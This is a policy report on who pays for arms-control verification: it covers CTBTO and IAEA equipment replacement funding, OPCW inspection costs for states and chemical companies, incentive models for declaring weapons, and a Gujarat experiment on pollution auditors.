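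| Year | Stations due for replacement | Stations replaced | Overdue at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 17 | 30 | 6 | 48 |
| 18 | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| 19–30 | 0 | 6 a year | Falls to 0 by year 30 |

At the worst point, 80 percent of the network is running on equipment past its working life. The last stations get new equipment when theirs is 27 years old. If the organisation had set aside €1.8 million a year from the start, by the end of year 15 it would have had the €27 million needed to replace everything on time.

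In practice, equipment fails at less regular intervals, which spreads out the costs somewhat. Planners can spread them further by replacing some equipment early and running the most robust equipment longer. The CTBTO keeps reliable parts past their planned life and gives priority to those that fail often or whose failure would cause long outages.

The CTBTO faces a similar spike. About 60 percent of its network was ready by October 2006, so those facilities will have been running for at least 20 years by the end of 2026, although many have since had new parts.

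### The risks of waiting

A €300,000 set of equipment with a 15-year life costs €20,000 a year, so running it for one more year saves about that much. Delaying replacement is worthwhile if the extra repairs and lost data cost less than that. This may well be true of a sturdy sensor near a city, but one emergency visit to fix a computer on a remote island could use up the saving.

Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy*, looked at the network's needs for 20 years from 2026. They work at the CTBTO but were giving their own views. They advise against running equipment until it fails, because a station could then send no data for a long time. Several of the risks they list make delay more expensive:

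- Spare parts for old equipment are becoming scarce, and stocks are running low.
- Specialised suppliers may disappear. The CTBTO would then have to find or develop a substitute and test it before using it at a station.
- Obsolete equipment costs more to maintain, and putting off work could lead to "run away" costs.
- Stations of similar age or in similar environments may fail at the same time.
- The organisation may lose engineers who know the equipment.

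They also warn that data authentication could become unreliable, for instance because of advances in quantum computing. A station might then appear to work normally while governments had less reason to trust its data.

A suggested fallback is to rely more on states' own monitoring and on voluntary help. The CTBTO would still receive some data, but it would depend more on the governments with the best equipment, and other governments might find the results less convincing.

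These problems can build up for years before they affect the data. In May 2026, the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) referred to growing "technical debt" in the network, meaning work that the organisation has put off and will have to pay for later. Three months later, the *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session* (2026) noted that data availability had remained high in the first half of the year. Both can be true because data availability shows how well the equipment works now, but not how much longer it will last.

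Underwater repairs are the most expensive. The CTBTO has successfully tested a prototype latch that would let a repair crew disconnect one part of a hydrophone station without disturbing the rest. The latch could make future repairs cheaper, but the CTBTO needs to test it further before using it.

### What the CTBTO spends, and the gap

In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 recapitalization projects (planned replacements or large-scale renovations of ageing equipment) and completed 13. It had 293 certified stations and 26 certified noble gas systems. At 13 projects a year, reaching each one once would take almost 25 years, much longer than a computer lasts, and a project may replace only part of a station.

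Besides the $23.5 million from its Capital Investment Fund, the CTBTO spent $11.9 million from other multi-year funds that year. The two amounts together made up 22 percent of its spending. They are not a complete measure of maintenance and replacement, because they leave out routine work paid for from the general budget. They may also include money for new stations.

Perez Campos and Grobbelaar call the funding gap "critical" but give no figure. The formula allows a rough estimate. From 1997 to 2025, members budgeted $557.6 million for the Capital Investment Fund, to install and upgrade stations. Taking that as the stations' replacement value, the annual need depends on how long the equipment lasts:

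| Average working life | Annual need | Shortfall against the $23.5 million spent from the fund in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $27.9 million | $4.4 million |
| 15 years | $37.2 million | $13.7 million |

The estimate could be too low, because much of the $557.6 million was spent at old prices and the total excludes what hosts paid. It could also be too high, because the total includes upgrades to stations that the fund had already paid to build. The other multi-year funds may also cover part of the shortfall. A gap of several million dollars a year is plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

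### Replacing the data centre's software

Software becomes harder to maintain as programmers add to it. By 2014 the International Data Centre in Vienna was using 16-year-old software with many later additions, duplicated code and outdated technology.

In *IDC Reengineering Phase 2 & 3 (RP2 & RP3) Cost Estimate Summary*, Prescott and Harris (2014) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, estimated the cost of rebuilding the system that processes seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data. They started from the amount of code in the American national data centre's system, assumed that about 80 percent of the Vienna software needed replacing, and ran simulations to allow for uncertainty. Their totals are in 2014 dollars, and they estimated an 80 percent chance of staying within each one.

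| Stage | CTBTO rebuilds alone | CTBTO builds on the US project |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | $7.2 million | $6.0 million |
| Development and transition | $118.8 million | $38.9 million |
| Total | $126.0 million | $44.9 million |

The United States was already modernising its own system, and Prescott and Harris assumed that the two systems could share 75 percent of their software. On that assumption, sharing would save the CTBTO $81 million if the American project were fully funded. Their cost estimates exclude the hardware for the finished system and its later maintenance.

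The new system was meant to last at least 20 years. Spread over that time, the cost is about $6.3 million a year if the CTBTO rebuilds alone and $2.2 million if it shares. The higher figure is 4.5 percent of its 2025 budget.

The CTBTO chose to build on versions of US software donated by the United States, adding what it needs for its own work. The project has taken longer than planned. Prescott and Harris expected development to begin in 2017 and finish in 2021, but the third phase began only in December 2018, and the CTBTO was still expecting major milestones in 2026.

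Sharing also creates a political problem, because the United States supplies much of the software that will help determine whether a signal was an explosion. The CTBTO reduced this problem by having experts from 25 national data centres test the program its analysts will use. Members can also analyse the raw data themselves, and Norway and France have contributed to other parts of the software.

### How the three bodies save

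All three bodies have a fund for large purchases, but the funds differ greatly in size and in how much of the need they cover.

| Body | Fund | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| CTBTO | Capital Investment Fund | Spent $23.5 million in 2025 |
| IAEA | Major Capital Investment Fund | €6.0 million from members in 2026, against a need of €34.2 million |
| OPCW | Major Capital Investment Fund | Target of €1.3–1.8 million over two years |

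The IAEA has the clearest plan, a ten-year list of major purchases that it updates every year and that now totals €367.6 million. But the €6.0 million from members' contributions covers only 18 percent of what it needs in 2026, and it hopes donors will provide the rest.

Replacement costs in the plan vary widely from year to year. The agency expects to need €5.4 million in 2027 and €18.8 million in 2034 for major safeguards equipment such as hand-held radiation detectors, surveillance systems and laboratory instruments. For 2026 and 2027 it needs €13.8 million, including money to replace a mass spectrometer, an instrument for analysing nuclear samples. The capital budget funds none of it. The agency does spend €25.0 million a year from its regular budget on providing and developing safeguards instruments, so inspectors still have equipment.

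By contrast, the agency's contribution to major repairs at its Vienna headquarters, €1.7 million in 2026, is fully funded. The agency shares the cost of these repairs with Austria and the other organisations in the complex, and they would easily notice a missed payment. The agency can delay replacing an old detector without missing a payment to anyone else.

The OPCW's fund is small even for an organisation of its size. If it could spend €1.8 million every two years, or €0.9 million a year, it would maintain €9 million of equipment with an average life of ten years. The OPCW put about as much from its 2023 surplus into cybersecurity and protecting its headquarters.

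### Why annual budgets discourage saving

In the 90-station example, the organisation has no equipment to replace for 15 years. Under ordinary annual budgeting, members would see €1.8 million unspent each year and ask for it back. In year 16 the organisation would have to ask for €9 million, five times the average, and members who want to freeze the budget would probably refuse. Staff who expect to lose unspent money also have a reason to spend it before the year ends, even on purchases that aren't urgent.

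A multi-year fund lets an organisation carry over money left from years when it spends less. The CTBTO already uses one to build stations. The OPCW has to exempt its special funds from some of its financial rules so that their balances carry forward.

Since 2009 the IAEA has transferred unspent money from its operating budget to its capital fund, so a department that saves on travel helps to pay for future equipment. This gives the secretariat a small incentive to ask for more than it needs. The transfers also shrink when budgets are tight, which is when the capital budget is likely to be short too.

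CTBTO members decide case by case. They gave up $12.4 million of their $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022–2023, including $9.9 million for maintaining and replacing stations. That would cover more than two years of the smaller shortfall estimated above, but less than one year of the larger. Members had already agreed in October 2025 to put any savings and efficiencies towards the monitoring network and training, according to *Philippines Calls on States to Uphold Moratorium on Nuclear Weapons Testing*.

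Governments have some good reasons to resist large reserves. They could use the money at home in the meantime, and an organisation with a full account has less need to justify its plans. The inspection account for Iraq shows that the concern is real, since it grew for years while no inspectors were in the country. A published replacement plan, a cap on the fund and a refund of any excess would address most of these objections.

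A fund also can't make up for contributions that never arrive. In June 2026 CTBTO members had still not agreed on an updated budget for 2027, and the European Union asked the secretariat to keep sharing its contingency plans (*EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-sixth session*, 2026). If the organisation runs short of cash, it can put off replacing a station more easily than paying its staff.

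## Costs borne by inspected companies and facility operators

The budgets of the treaty bodies don't show what inspected companies spend. Some of this spending is on record for American chemical plants. The U.S. Code requires the government to tell Congress each year what inspections cost American firms, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires each inspected plant to report the inspection's total cost to it within 90 days.

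### A chemical plant from declaration to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention ranks chemicals by risk. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little use outside weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 lists possible weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in ballpoint ink and armies have used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and a fourth category covers many other organic chemicals.

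A plant that makes thiodiglycol must declare each year how much it produced and how much it expects to produce the next year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that deals with chemical companies, estimates that this declaration, for Schedule 2 chemicals, takes 11.9 hours. At the Bureau's rate of $56.52 an hour, that costs about $670. A plant making only unscheduled organic chemicals needs 5.3 hours for its declaration. It can file a shorter form if nothing has changed since the previous year, but this saves only 12 minutes because staff must still collect the same information.

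The OPCW then picks some of the declared plants for inspection. The Indian National Authority's training manual for government escorts, *Chemical Industry Inspections*, gives the notice period as at least 48 hours for a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for the two lower-risk categories. In that time the company has to assemble its records, identify its trade secrets, prepare a briefing and plan a tour that avoids sensitive areas.

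A Schedule 2 inspection can last 96 hours, and the others 24. It starts with a briefing of up to three hours. At a Schedule 2 plant the inspectors also ask for a material balance covering the current year and the three before it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*:

opening stock + production = transfers + closing stock

If the plant started the year with 10 tonnes, made 50 and shipped 52, it should have 8 left. Staff have to explain any difference, such as one caused by waste or residue in drums. They may also have to explain alarms, protective clothing and armed guards, which are routine at American plants but could be signs of weapons production.

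The inspectors review their preliminary findings with the company and the escorts within 24 hours of finishing, and write the final report within 10 days. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an American company then has at least seven working days to send comments to the government.

| Payer | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Company | Records, staff time, legal advice, training, protection of trade secrets, lost production |
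| National government | Escorts' salaries and travel, advice to the plant before the visit |
| OPCW, from all members' contributions | Inspectors' salaries, flights and accommodation |

The host government often pays for the inspectors' hotels and local transport first, and the convention requires the OPCW to reimburse it. This arrangement has never covered the inspected company's own costs. When the OPCW cut industry inspections to save money in January 2001, it also stopped reimbursing governments for them, so governments had to cover those bills in the meantime.

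### What American companies reported

Inspections of American industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention began in May 2000. The first seven companies inspected told the GAO that their costs ranged from $6,000 to $107,000, according to *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000), which went to Congress that September.

The highest figure is almost 18 times the lowest, partly because the companies counted different things. One included its first declaration and a briefing for executives at headquarters. Another included a practice inspection. Two hired outside lawyers, and one shut down production for safety reasons and counted the lost business. The GAO did not audit any of the figures.

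Later averages are lower. The table compares the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 statement with its 2016 *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Paperwork Reduction Act Analysis*, which covers inspections in fiscal year 2015.

| Per inspection | 2016 statement | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inspections | 14 | 21 |
| Average cost reported by companies | $7,218 | $11,928 |
| Average cost to the US government | $15,686 | $24,731 |
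| Bureau's estimate of company staff time | 577 hours | 577 hours |
| Value of that time at the Bureau's hourly rate | $30,133 | $32,612 |

By the companies' own figures, they paid about a third of what each inspection cost the American side, and taxpayers paid the rest.

The estimate of 577 hours of staff time doesn't fit these figures. If those hours cost $11,928, the staff earned less than $21 an hour, which is implausible for plant managers and lawyers. At the Bureau's own rate, $11,928 pays for 211 hours. The estimate comes from mock inspections at one Schedule 1 plant and one Schedule 2 plant before the regulations took effect. The Bureau also says it is based on industry reports, but the estimate is identical in both statements, so the Bureau has probably not updated it.

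The reported costs are a better guide to an ordinary visit than the mock inspections, which tested the two most demanding categories. A visit to a plant making unscheduled chemicals typically lasts two days. However, companies don't have to itemise their costs, and the reported average leaves out the value of profitable work that staff could have done instead. Even if the true cost were twice that average, it would be well below the roughly €158,000 the OPCW budgets per industrial inspection.

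### Were the forecasts right?

Before the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, opponents predicted a heavy burden on business. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) warned that up to 8,000 companies might face new reporting requirements and "large, uncompensated annual costs". The Eagle Forum's *Senate Should Reject the Chemical Weapons Convention* cited an official estimate of 2,175 companies and other estimates of 10,000 production facilities.

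The actual number of companies is much smaller. Brock put it at over 300 in 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) lists 725 respondents, but according to the Bureau's fuller statement, these are 675 forms and about 50 requests for information. Some companies file several forms, so there are fewer companies than forms, and even the official forecast was at least three times too high. Exemptions agreed later may explain part of the difference.

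Opponents also overestimated the number of inspections. *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a paper by the Senate Republican Policy Committee, predicted inspections at thousands of private facilities. At 21 inspections a year, it would take almost half a century to inspect 1,000 facilities.

The forecast for paperwork looks accurate, but nobody has really tested it. In 1997 the Commerce Department expected 2.5 to 9 hours of work per chemical. The Bureau now estimates 2.5 to 11.9 hours for an annual declaration, but these figures come from a trial held before the programme began, with nine companies, only two of which tried the Schedule 3 forms. For Schedule 2, the Bureau multiplied the time per page on a simpler form by the number of pages.

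Industrial espionage was the more serious worry. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opened a hearing on the treaty's effects on business by warning that foreign competitors could abuse the treaty to steal secrets. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, told the same committee that it would be "a godsend" to foreign intelligence agencies.

The seven companies in Brock's testimony believed they had protected their secrets. One moved unrelated barrels to a room that inspectors wouldn't enter, another covered labels on its pipes, and a third kept sensitive information off its control room screens. Some prepared summaries so that inspectors didn't have to see raw production data. Inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the OPCW, and the United States had barred Cuban and Iranian inspectors. The companies could still be wrong,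 because some of these inspections were only weeks old and a company may not find out for years that someone has stolen a process.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the larger companies, supported the treaty despite these risks. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions, which the association said could affect about $600 million of American chemical trade a year. Critics pointed to the association's own upper estimate for exports alone, which was $227 million. In the 2025 statement, inspections cost companies $250,488 in total, and declarations took an estimated 3,698 hours, worth about $209,000. Together these costs equal 0.2 percent of the critics' figure, so the treaty was a bargain for the industry as a whole, though less clearly so for a small company that exported nothing.

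### What a nuclear operator pays for

A nuclear operator's costs are harder to separate from its normal spending. It has to measure the uranium and plutonium entering and leaving the plant, record every movement and take a physical inventory, usually once a year. But it would do much of this even without IAEA safeguards, because the fuel is valuable and the national regulator wants to know where it is. Safeguards add reports in the agency's format, extra measurements and the time staff spend with inspectors, who need escorts and radiation protection.

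Cameras and seals take up little of the operator's money once they are in place. Suppose that a plant has ten cameras using 50 watts each and that electricity costs €0.15 per kilowatt-hour. A year's power costs:

0.5 kW × 8,760 hours × €0.15 ≈ €660

Interrupting production costs far more. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells its electricity at €60 per megawatt-hour, one lost day costs:

1,000 MW × 24 hours × €60 = €1.44 million

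To avoid lost production, operators and inspectors try to hold the yearly inventory check during a refuelling shutdown, when the reactor is already stopped. An operator who stops production before the IAEA has promised compensation may bear the whole loss.

Design changes are more expensive after a plant is built. At the drawing stage, an engineer can easily add a cable duct, a clear line of sight for a camera or a valve that inspectors can seal. In a working plant, the same change may require drilling through a shielded wall in a radioactive area, a new safety review and a shutdown. At Rokkasho, the operator had to cut metal sheaths out of a tank to correct the safeguards readings.

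The IAEA encourages designers to plan for inspections from the start, an approach called "safeguards by design". Whether a particular feature is worth adding early depends on how likely the inspectors are to need it. If a duct costs €20,000 during construction and €500,000 afterwards, adding it early pays off when the chance of needing it is above:

€20,000 ÷ €500,000 = 4%

These prices are invented, but their ratio shows why planners can reasonably include features that inspectors may never use. But early design has costs too, because the IAEA has to review plans for plants that may open years late or not at all, and its equipment may change in the meantime.

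### Taxes, fees and compensation

In the United States, general taxation pays for the escorts and for the Bureau of Industry and Security's work with companies. The Bureau aims to limit disruption and protect confidential information during a visit, which saves companies some money indirectly. Companies can also claim compensation if an inspection deprives them of property. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* treats the acts of OPCW inspectors as acts of the United States for this purpose, so a company can sue the U.S. government. An ordinary federal court can hear claims of up to $10,000. Companies probably can't claim for routine staff time, since it involves no loss of property.

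The Indian government plays a similar role. India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000 gives the treaty the force of law, and officials arrange the inspectors' reception, customs clearance, accommodation and transport. They must get the team from Delhi to the plant within 12 hours of its arrival. The company provides the records and the people who can explain them.

Australia provides less compensation for damage. Under the Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (1994), the country is not liable for what the OPCW does or fails to do, although the act provides for compensation for damage to electronic equipment. An Australian company that lost a trade secret to an inspector would therefore have to seek compensation from the OPCW, whose inspectors have diplomatic immunity unless the organisation waives it.

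Australia also charges its uranium producers a levy, under the Nuclear Safeguards (Producers of Uranium Ore Concentrates) Charge Act 1993. Such a levy makes sense where a few companies profit from a trade that depends on safeguards, since foreign buyers may use Australian uranium only for peaceful purposes. It would be harder to justify for hundreds of chemical plants, most of which are unlikely to be inspected in a given year.

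### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, mostly affecting drug companies. Brock's testimony was meant to show what those companies could learn from the chemical industry. The drug companies were worried about the cost of inspections, the loss of trade secrets, and the damage to their reputations if the public heard that inspectors were looking for biological weapons at their sites.

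Inspections seemed to carry little risk of bad publicity for chemical companies. None reported any, whether they had told their neighbours about the inspection in advance or kept quiet. Brock expected the risk for drug companies to be similar.

Trade secrets were a harder problem. A chemical company can protect them by covering a label or moving a barrel, but a competitor may learn enough from a sample of a drug company's product alone to gain an advantage. If the product comes from a specially developed microbe, the sample may even contain the microbe needed to make more.

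In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed because they required consensus. The US government argued that the protocol would not make cheating much easier to detect, and that visits would endanger confidential business information, as companies had feared, and national security, including the government's own biodefence work.

The cost of inspections can explain little. Even at ten times the 2025 average for a chemical plant, an inspection would have cost a drug company about $120,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of developing a new medicine.

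Confidentiality explains more of the protocol's failure, but stronger protection for companies would probably not have saved it. Inspectors can check a thiodiglycol plant by comparing its stocks with its production. That doesn't work for bacteria, because a company can grow a large batch from a vial too small to appear in any inventory, then clean the equipment. Inspectors would have needed more intrusive access to be as confident, which would have put more secrets at risk. Restricting their access to protect secrets would have strengthened the American argument that the visits couldn't detect much.

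## How the choice of payer changes behaviour

Money explains little about the failure of the biological weapons protocol, but who pays for verification may still affect what governments declare, how fast they disarm and how many inspections they vote for.

Charging the inspected party seems fair, since a state that never built chemical weapons did nothing to make the inspections necessary. It may also encourage a state that has these weapons to destroy them sooner, because the bills stop when the weapons are gone.

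Supporters of collective funding point out that all members benefit when inspectors confirm that a stockpile no longer exists. An inspectorate funded by all its members also depends less on the governments it may have to criticise. And a state that expects no bill has less reason to stay out of the treaty or leave a site off its declaration.

Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) attributes this partly to the treaty's comprehensive and non-discriminatory terms. That explanation doesn't favour either way of paying, because "possessor pays" also treats all possessors alike. Of the four states still outside in 2017, Israel and Egypt kept their chemical capabilities ambiguous for strategic reasons, and free inspections would hardly have changed that.

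### When is it worth declaring?

Suppose that a state has an old weapons factory that no other government knows about. If it declares the factory, it pays a verification bill, c. If it hides the factory, others may discover it, with probability p, and the state then suffers a penalty, P, such as sanctions. If nothing else matters, the state declares when:

c < p × P

The table uses invented numbers, in millions of euros.

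| Situation | Bill (c) | Chance of detection (p) | Penalty (P) | Expected penalty (p × P) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 | 10% | 15.0 | 1.50 | Hide |
| Other members pay half the bill | 1.0 | 10% | 15.0 | 1.50 | Declare |
| Stronger inspectorate | 2.0 | 15% | 15.0 | 2.25 | Declare |
| Stronger inspectorate, but allies weaken the sanctions | 2.0 | 15% | 7.5 | 1.13 | Hide |

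From the starting point, either a subsidy above €500,000 or a chance of detection above 13.3 percent would change the state's choice. But a subsidy also goes to states that would have declared anyway. If ten states have such factories and six would declare them without help, offering €600,000 to each state costs €6 million and produces four extra declarations, at €1.5 million each. Better detection would be better value if it produced the same four declarations for less than €6 million.

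For actual weapons, the formula leaves out two larger costs. The state has to destroy what it declares, at a cost D, and it loses the weapons' military value, V. It therefore declares only if:

c + D + V < p × P

If destruction costs €200 million, halving a €2 million verification bill lowers the cost of declaring by half a percent, and by less once V is counted.

The longer formula fits the suspected cases better. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) reports that in 2001 the US State Department judged that China, Iran, Russia and Sudan had not fully declared their chemical weapons programmes. These were American accusations, not OPCW findings. If Iran was trying to keep and modernise parts of its programme, as the department believed, an offer to pay for inspections would not have changed its decision. Syria declared its weapons when it faced the threat of air strikes, which made P very large.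 It still hid part of its programme, where the chance of detection was presumably lower.

Members also have to pay for the paperwork the convention requires. By October 2003, nearly a third of them had failed to submit their annual declarations on time, although most of those late members faced no OPCW bill for inspections. GAO reports that many national offices responsible for declarations lacked money and staff. Paying for inspectors doesn't fix that shortage, so a grant to the national office may do more for a poor country than free inspections.

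### Did the bills speed up chemical disarmament?

The way the OPCW charged for inspections gave states with chemical weapons a slight reason to delay destroying them. Between 1997 and 2003, its inspectors visited each weapons store about once a year. At 2001 rates, a five-day visit by seven people cost the state about €7,800 in salaries. A working destruction plant had inspectors all year round, at a cost of about €456,000 a year in salaries. A state's salary bill for a site could therefore rise nearly sixtyfold when it began destroying its weapons there. But once the plant was running, the state saved money by finishing sooner.

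These sums were too small to affect behaviour much. By February 2002 the OPCW had invoiced all possessor states a total of $15.5 million, according to GAO. By September 2003 the United States alone had spent $11.4 billion on its destruction programme, more than 700 times as much, though over a longer period. It expected the programme to cost $24 billion in total.

GAO attributed the American delays to plant safety problems, environmental requirements and funding shortfalls. Van Ham and colleagues add that public opposition forced the government to look for alternatives to incinerators. The delays were expensive, and GAO calculated in 2003 how much they had added to costs at the incineration sites. If those costs could not get the government to finish sooner, paying a few million dollars for inspectors probably would not have either.

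In 2004 GAO projected that the United States would finish destroying its chemical weapons in 2014 and Russia in 2027. Russia finished in 2017, after receiving foreign aid and greatly increasing its own spending. The United States finished in 2023. The OPCW used the same formula to bill both countries, so the formula can't explain why Russia finished first. India, which also paid to destroy its own weapons but had a far smaller stockpile, finished by March 2009, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014).

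Possessors faced few consequences for missing the deadline. By December 2011 it was clear that Libya, Russia and the United States would not finish destroying their chemical weapons by April 2012, the latest date the convention allowed. The members made special arrangements for them instead of using their power to suspend a state's rights. Iran called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and wanted the members to report it to the United Nations.

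A possessor that pays by the inspector-day is also likely to prefer instruments to inspectors. By 2004 the OPCW was exploring greater use of monitoring and recording instruments at destruction plants so that it could keep fewer inspectors there. But GAO describes this as a joint effort by the organisation and its members, not as a demand from possessors.

The other members also had a reason to want fewer inspectors. OPCW officials told GAO that possessors reimbursed about two-thirds of the expenses of inspecting destruction plants, and the whole membership shared the rest. (The reimbursed share in the 2001 budget was only 24 percent, probably because that figure also covers the inspectors' time between missions.) To save money elsewhere, the OPCW cut most teams visiting weapons stores from eight people to six and prepared one-year contracts for part-time inspectors. Possessors may have pressed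 for instruments in private, but the record contains no evidence of it.

### Holding back from a shared budget

Under collective funding, a member with a share s of the budget pays s × C for an inspectorate that costs C. Suppose that 100 members each pay 1 percent of a €10 million inspectorate, and that each gains security it values at €200,000. Each member pays:

0.01 × €10 million = €100,000

When everyone pays, each member comes out €100,000 ahead. If one member doesn't pay and the inspectorate shrinks by 1 percent, that member loses €2,000 worth of security but saves €100,000. If all the members reason this way, they end up with no inspectorate, and each is €100,000 worse off than if everyone had paid.

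A large member loses more by not paying. If its share of both the cost and the benefit is 22 percent, it saves €2.2 million but loses 22 percent of a benefit worth €4.4 million, or €968,000. That is 44 cents for each euro it withholds, compared with 2 cents for the small member. Both still gain by not paying, which is why treaty bodies make contributions compulsory and take away the votes of members that fall too far behind on payments.

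Small members do default, as the model predicts. In 2002, GAO found that 16 states had paid the OPCW nothing since before it opened in 1997. But some of the debts, such as Burundi's $9,058, were so small that poverty or poor administration is as likely an explanation as a deliberate choice not to pay.

The model fits the largest payer less well. In 2002 the United States was providing the OPCW with $2 million on top of its regular contribution, partly to restore inspections that the organisation had cut. In 2026 it probably owed most of the OPCW's unpaid contributions. Its share of the budget was about 22 percent both times, so something other than its share must explain the change.

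### Who wants more inspections?

Because of the same arithmetic, members view a proposal to add inspections very differently. The table uses the roughly €31,000 that each additional industrial inspection adds to the OPCW's 2027 budget.

| Payer | Its price for one more inspection | What it has reason to want |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state, if it pays in full | €31,000 | Fewer visits |
| Member with a 22 percent share | €6,820 | A limit on the total |
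| Member with a 1 percent share | €310 | More visits, mostly elsewhere |
| Member with the minimum 0.001 percent share | €0.31 | More visits, mostly elsewhere |
| Donor | Whatever it chooses to give | Visits that serve its own purposes |
| State sending its own inspectors | The full cost | Only visits it considers worth the money |

Being inspected costs money. An inspection of an American chemical plant costs the company and the US government about $36,700 combined, several times the US share of what the OPCW spends on each additional inspection. A government can therefore save money by having fewer inspections at home, even under collective funding.

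Possessors behaved partly as the table predicts. Kelle writes that in the dispute over inspectors' salaries, the United States and Russia kept pressing for a smaller bill even though other members thought they were close to violating the "possessor pays" principle. But the two countries were arguing about the price of an inspector-day, not the number of inspections. The convention required inspectors to be present whenever a destruction plant was running, so possessors had little room to ask for fewer inspections.

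Because of this rule, the money shortages of 2001 and 2002 mainly reduced industrial inspections. In 2002 the OPCW carried out only 85 of the 132 it had planned. In 2003 it completed all 132.

Challenge inspections don't fit easily with the idea that states want more of what others pay for. A member that requests one in good faith pays nothing extra, yet none is publicly known to have done so. Van Ham and colleagues mention two obstacles, the fear of retaliation and the difficulty of collecting enough evidence, and making inspections free removes neither.

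### Pollution audits in Gujarat

No treaty body has ever assigned payers at random to test the effect, but researchers have done so with pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

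- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

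Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had invented readings that wouldn't attract attention.

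Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most.

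The researchers introduced the changes as one package, so they can't say how much the central pool achieved by itself. They think the parts depend on one another. For instance, if the fee rose without checks, a plant could still bribe its auditor. The higher fee alone is also unlikely to explain the results, because it paid auditors about 21,000 rupees more per audit, while visiting the plant and testing samples properly cost an extra 26,000. Non-randomised evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

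The experiment is also relevant to the declaration model, because plants in the new system got their audits free. They were not clearly more likely to submit one. In the first year 70 percent did so, compared with 74 percent of the other plants, and in the second year 70 percent did, compared with 64 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant. Plants no longer paid the bill, c, but an honest audit also made a penalty more likely, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

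### Why states are harder to influence than firms

Honest audits worked in Gujarat partly because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants at least once. The OPCW has no comparable power. Its members can suspend a state's rights or take a serious case to the United Nations, but in 2011 they were unwilling to suspend even states about to miss the final deadline.

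A plant in Gujarat can't opt out of the law and stay in business there, but a state can refuse to join a treaty or withdraw from it, so a heavy bill may do more harm in a treaty. A government may also accept costs that no company would if it thinks its survival depends on a weapon.

The conflict of interest that the researchers removed is a greater danger when a company hires its own inspector than it is for treaty bodies. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were competing for work, and a reputation for leniency could win them clients. A state that dislikes the OPCW's inspectors can't hire different ones.

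### Who chooses and dismisses the inspector

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors as well as who paid them. In arms control, too, these powers don't always go together.

| Inspection | Who pays | Who chooses the inspectors | Who can end their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring someone else, or the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | A central pool | Researchers, at random | The regulator |
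| OPCW visit to a weapons site | The possessor and all members | The OPCW, though a state can refuse some | The OPCW |
| New START | The inspecting government | The inspecting government | The inspecting government |

A possessor that pays the OPCW has much less power over its inspectors than a plant has over an auditor it pays, because the OPCW chooses the team and sends the invoice after the visit. The possessor can pay late, which hurts the organisation, but it can't reward an individual inspector for a favourable report.

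The terms of a payment can matter more than its size. Around 2002 the United States paid $170,000 for a consultant to help the OPCW with its budget. Because he counted as OPCW staff, he did not have to give the State Department any written analysis. The United States put an additional $2 million that year into a trust fund, which the OPCW could spend only on activities the United States agreed to.

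The power to dismiss the head of an inspection body doesn't depend on payment. The United States was the OPCW's largest payer, but it needed other governments' votes to remove Bustani as Director-General in 2002. It had accused him of trying to interfere in UN inspections in Iraq.

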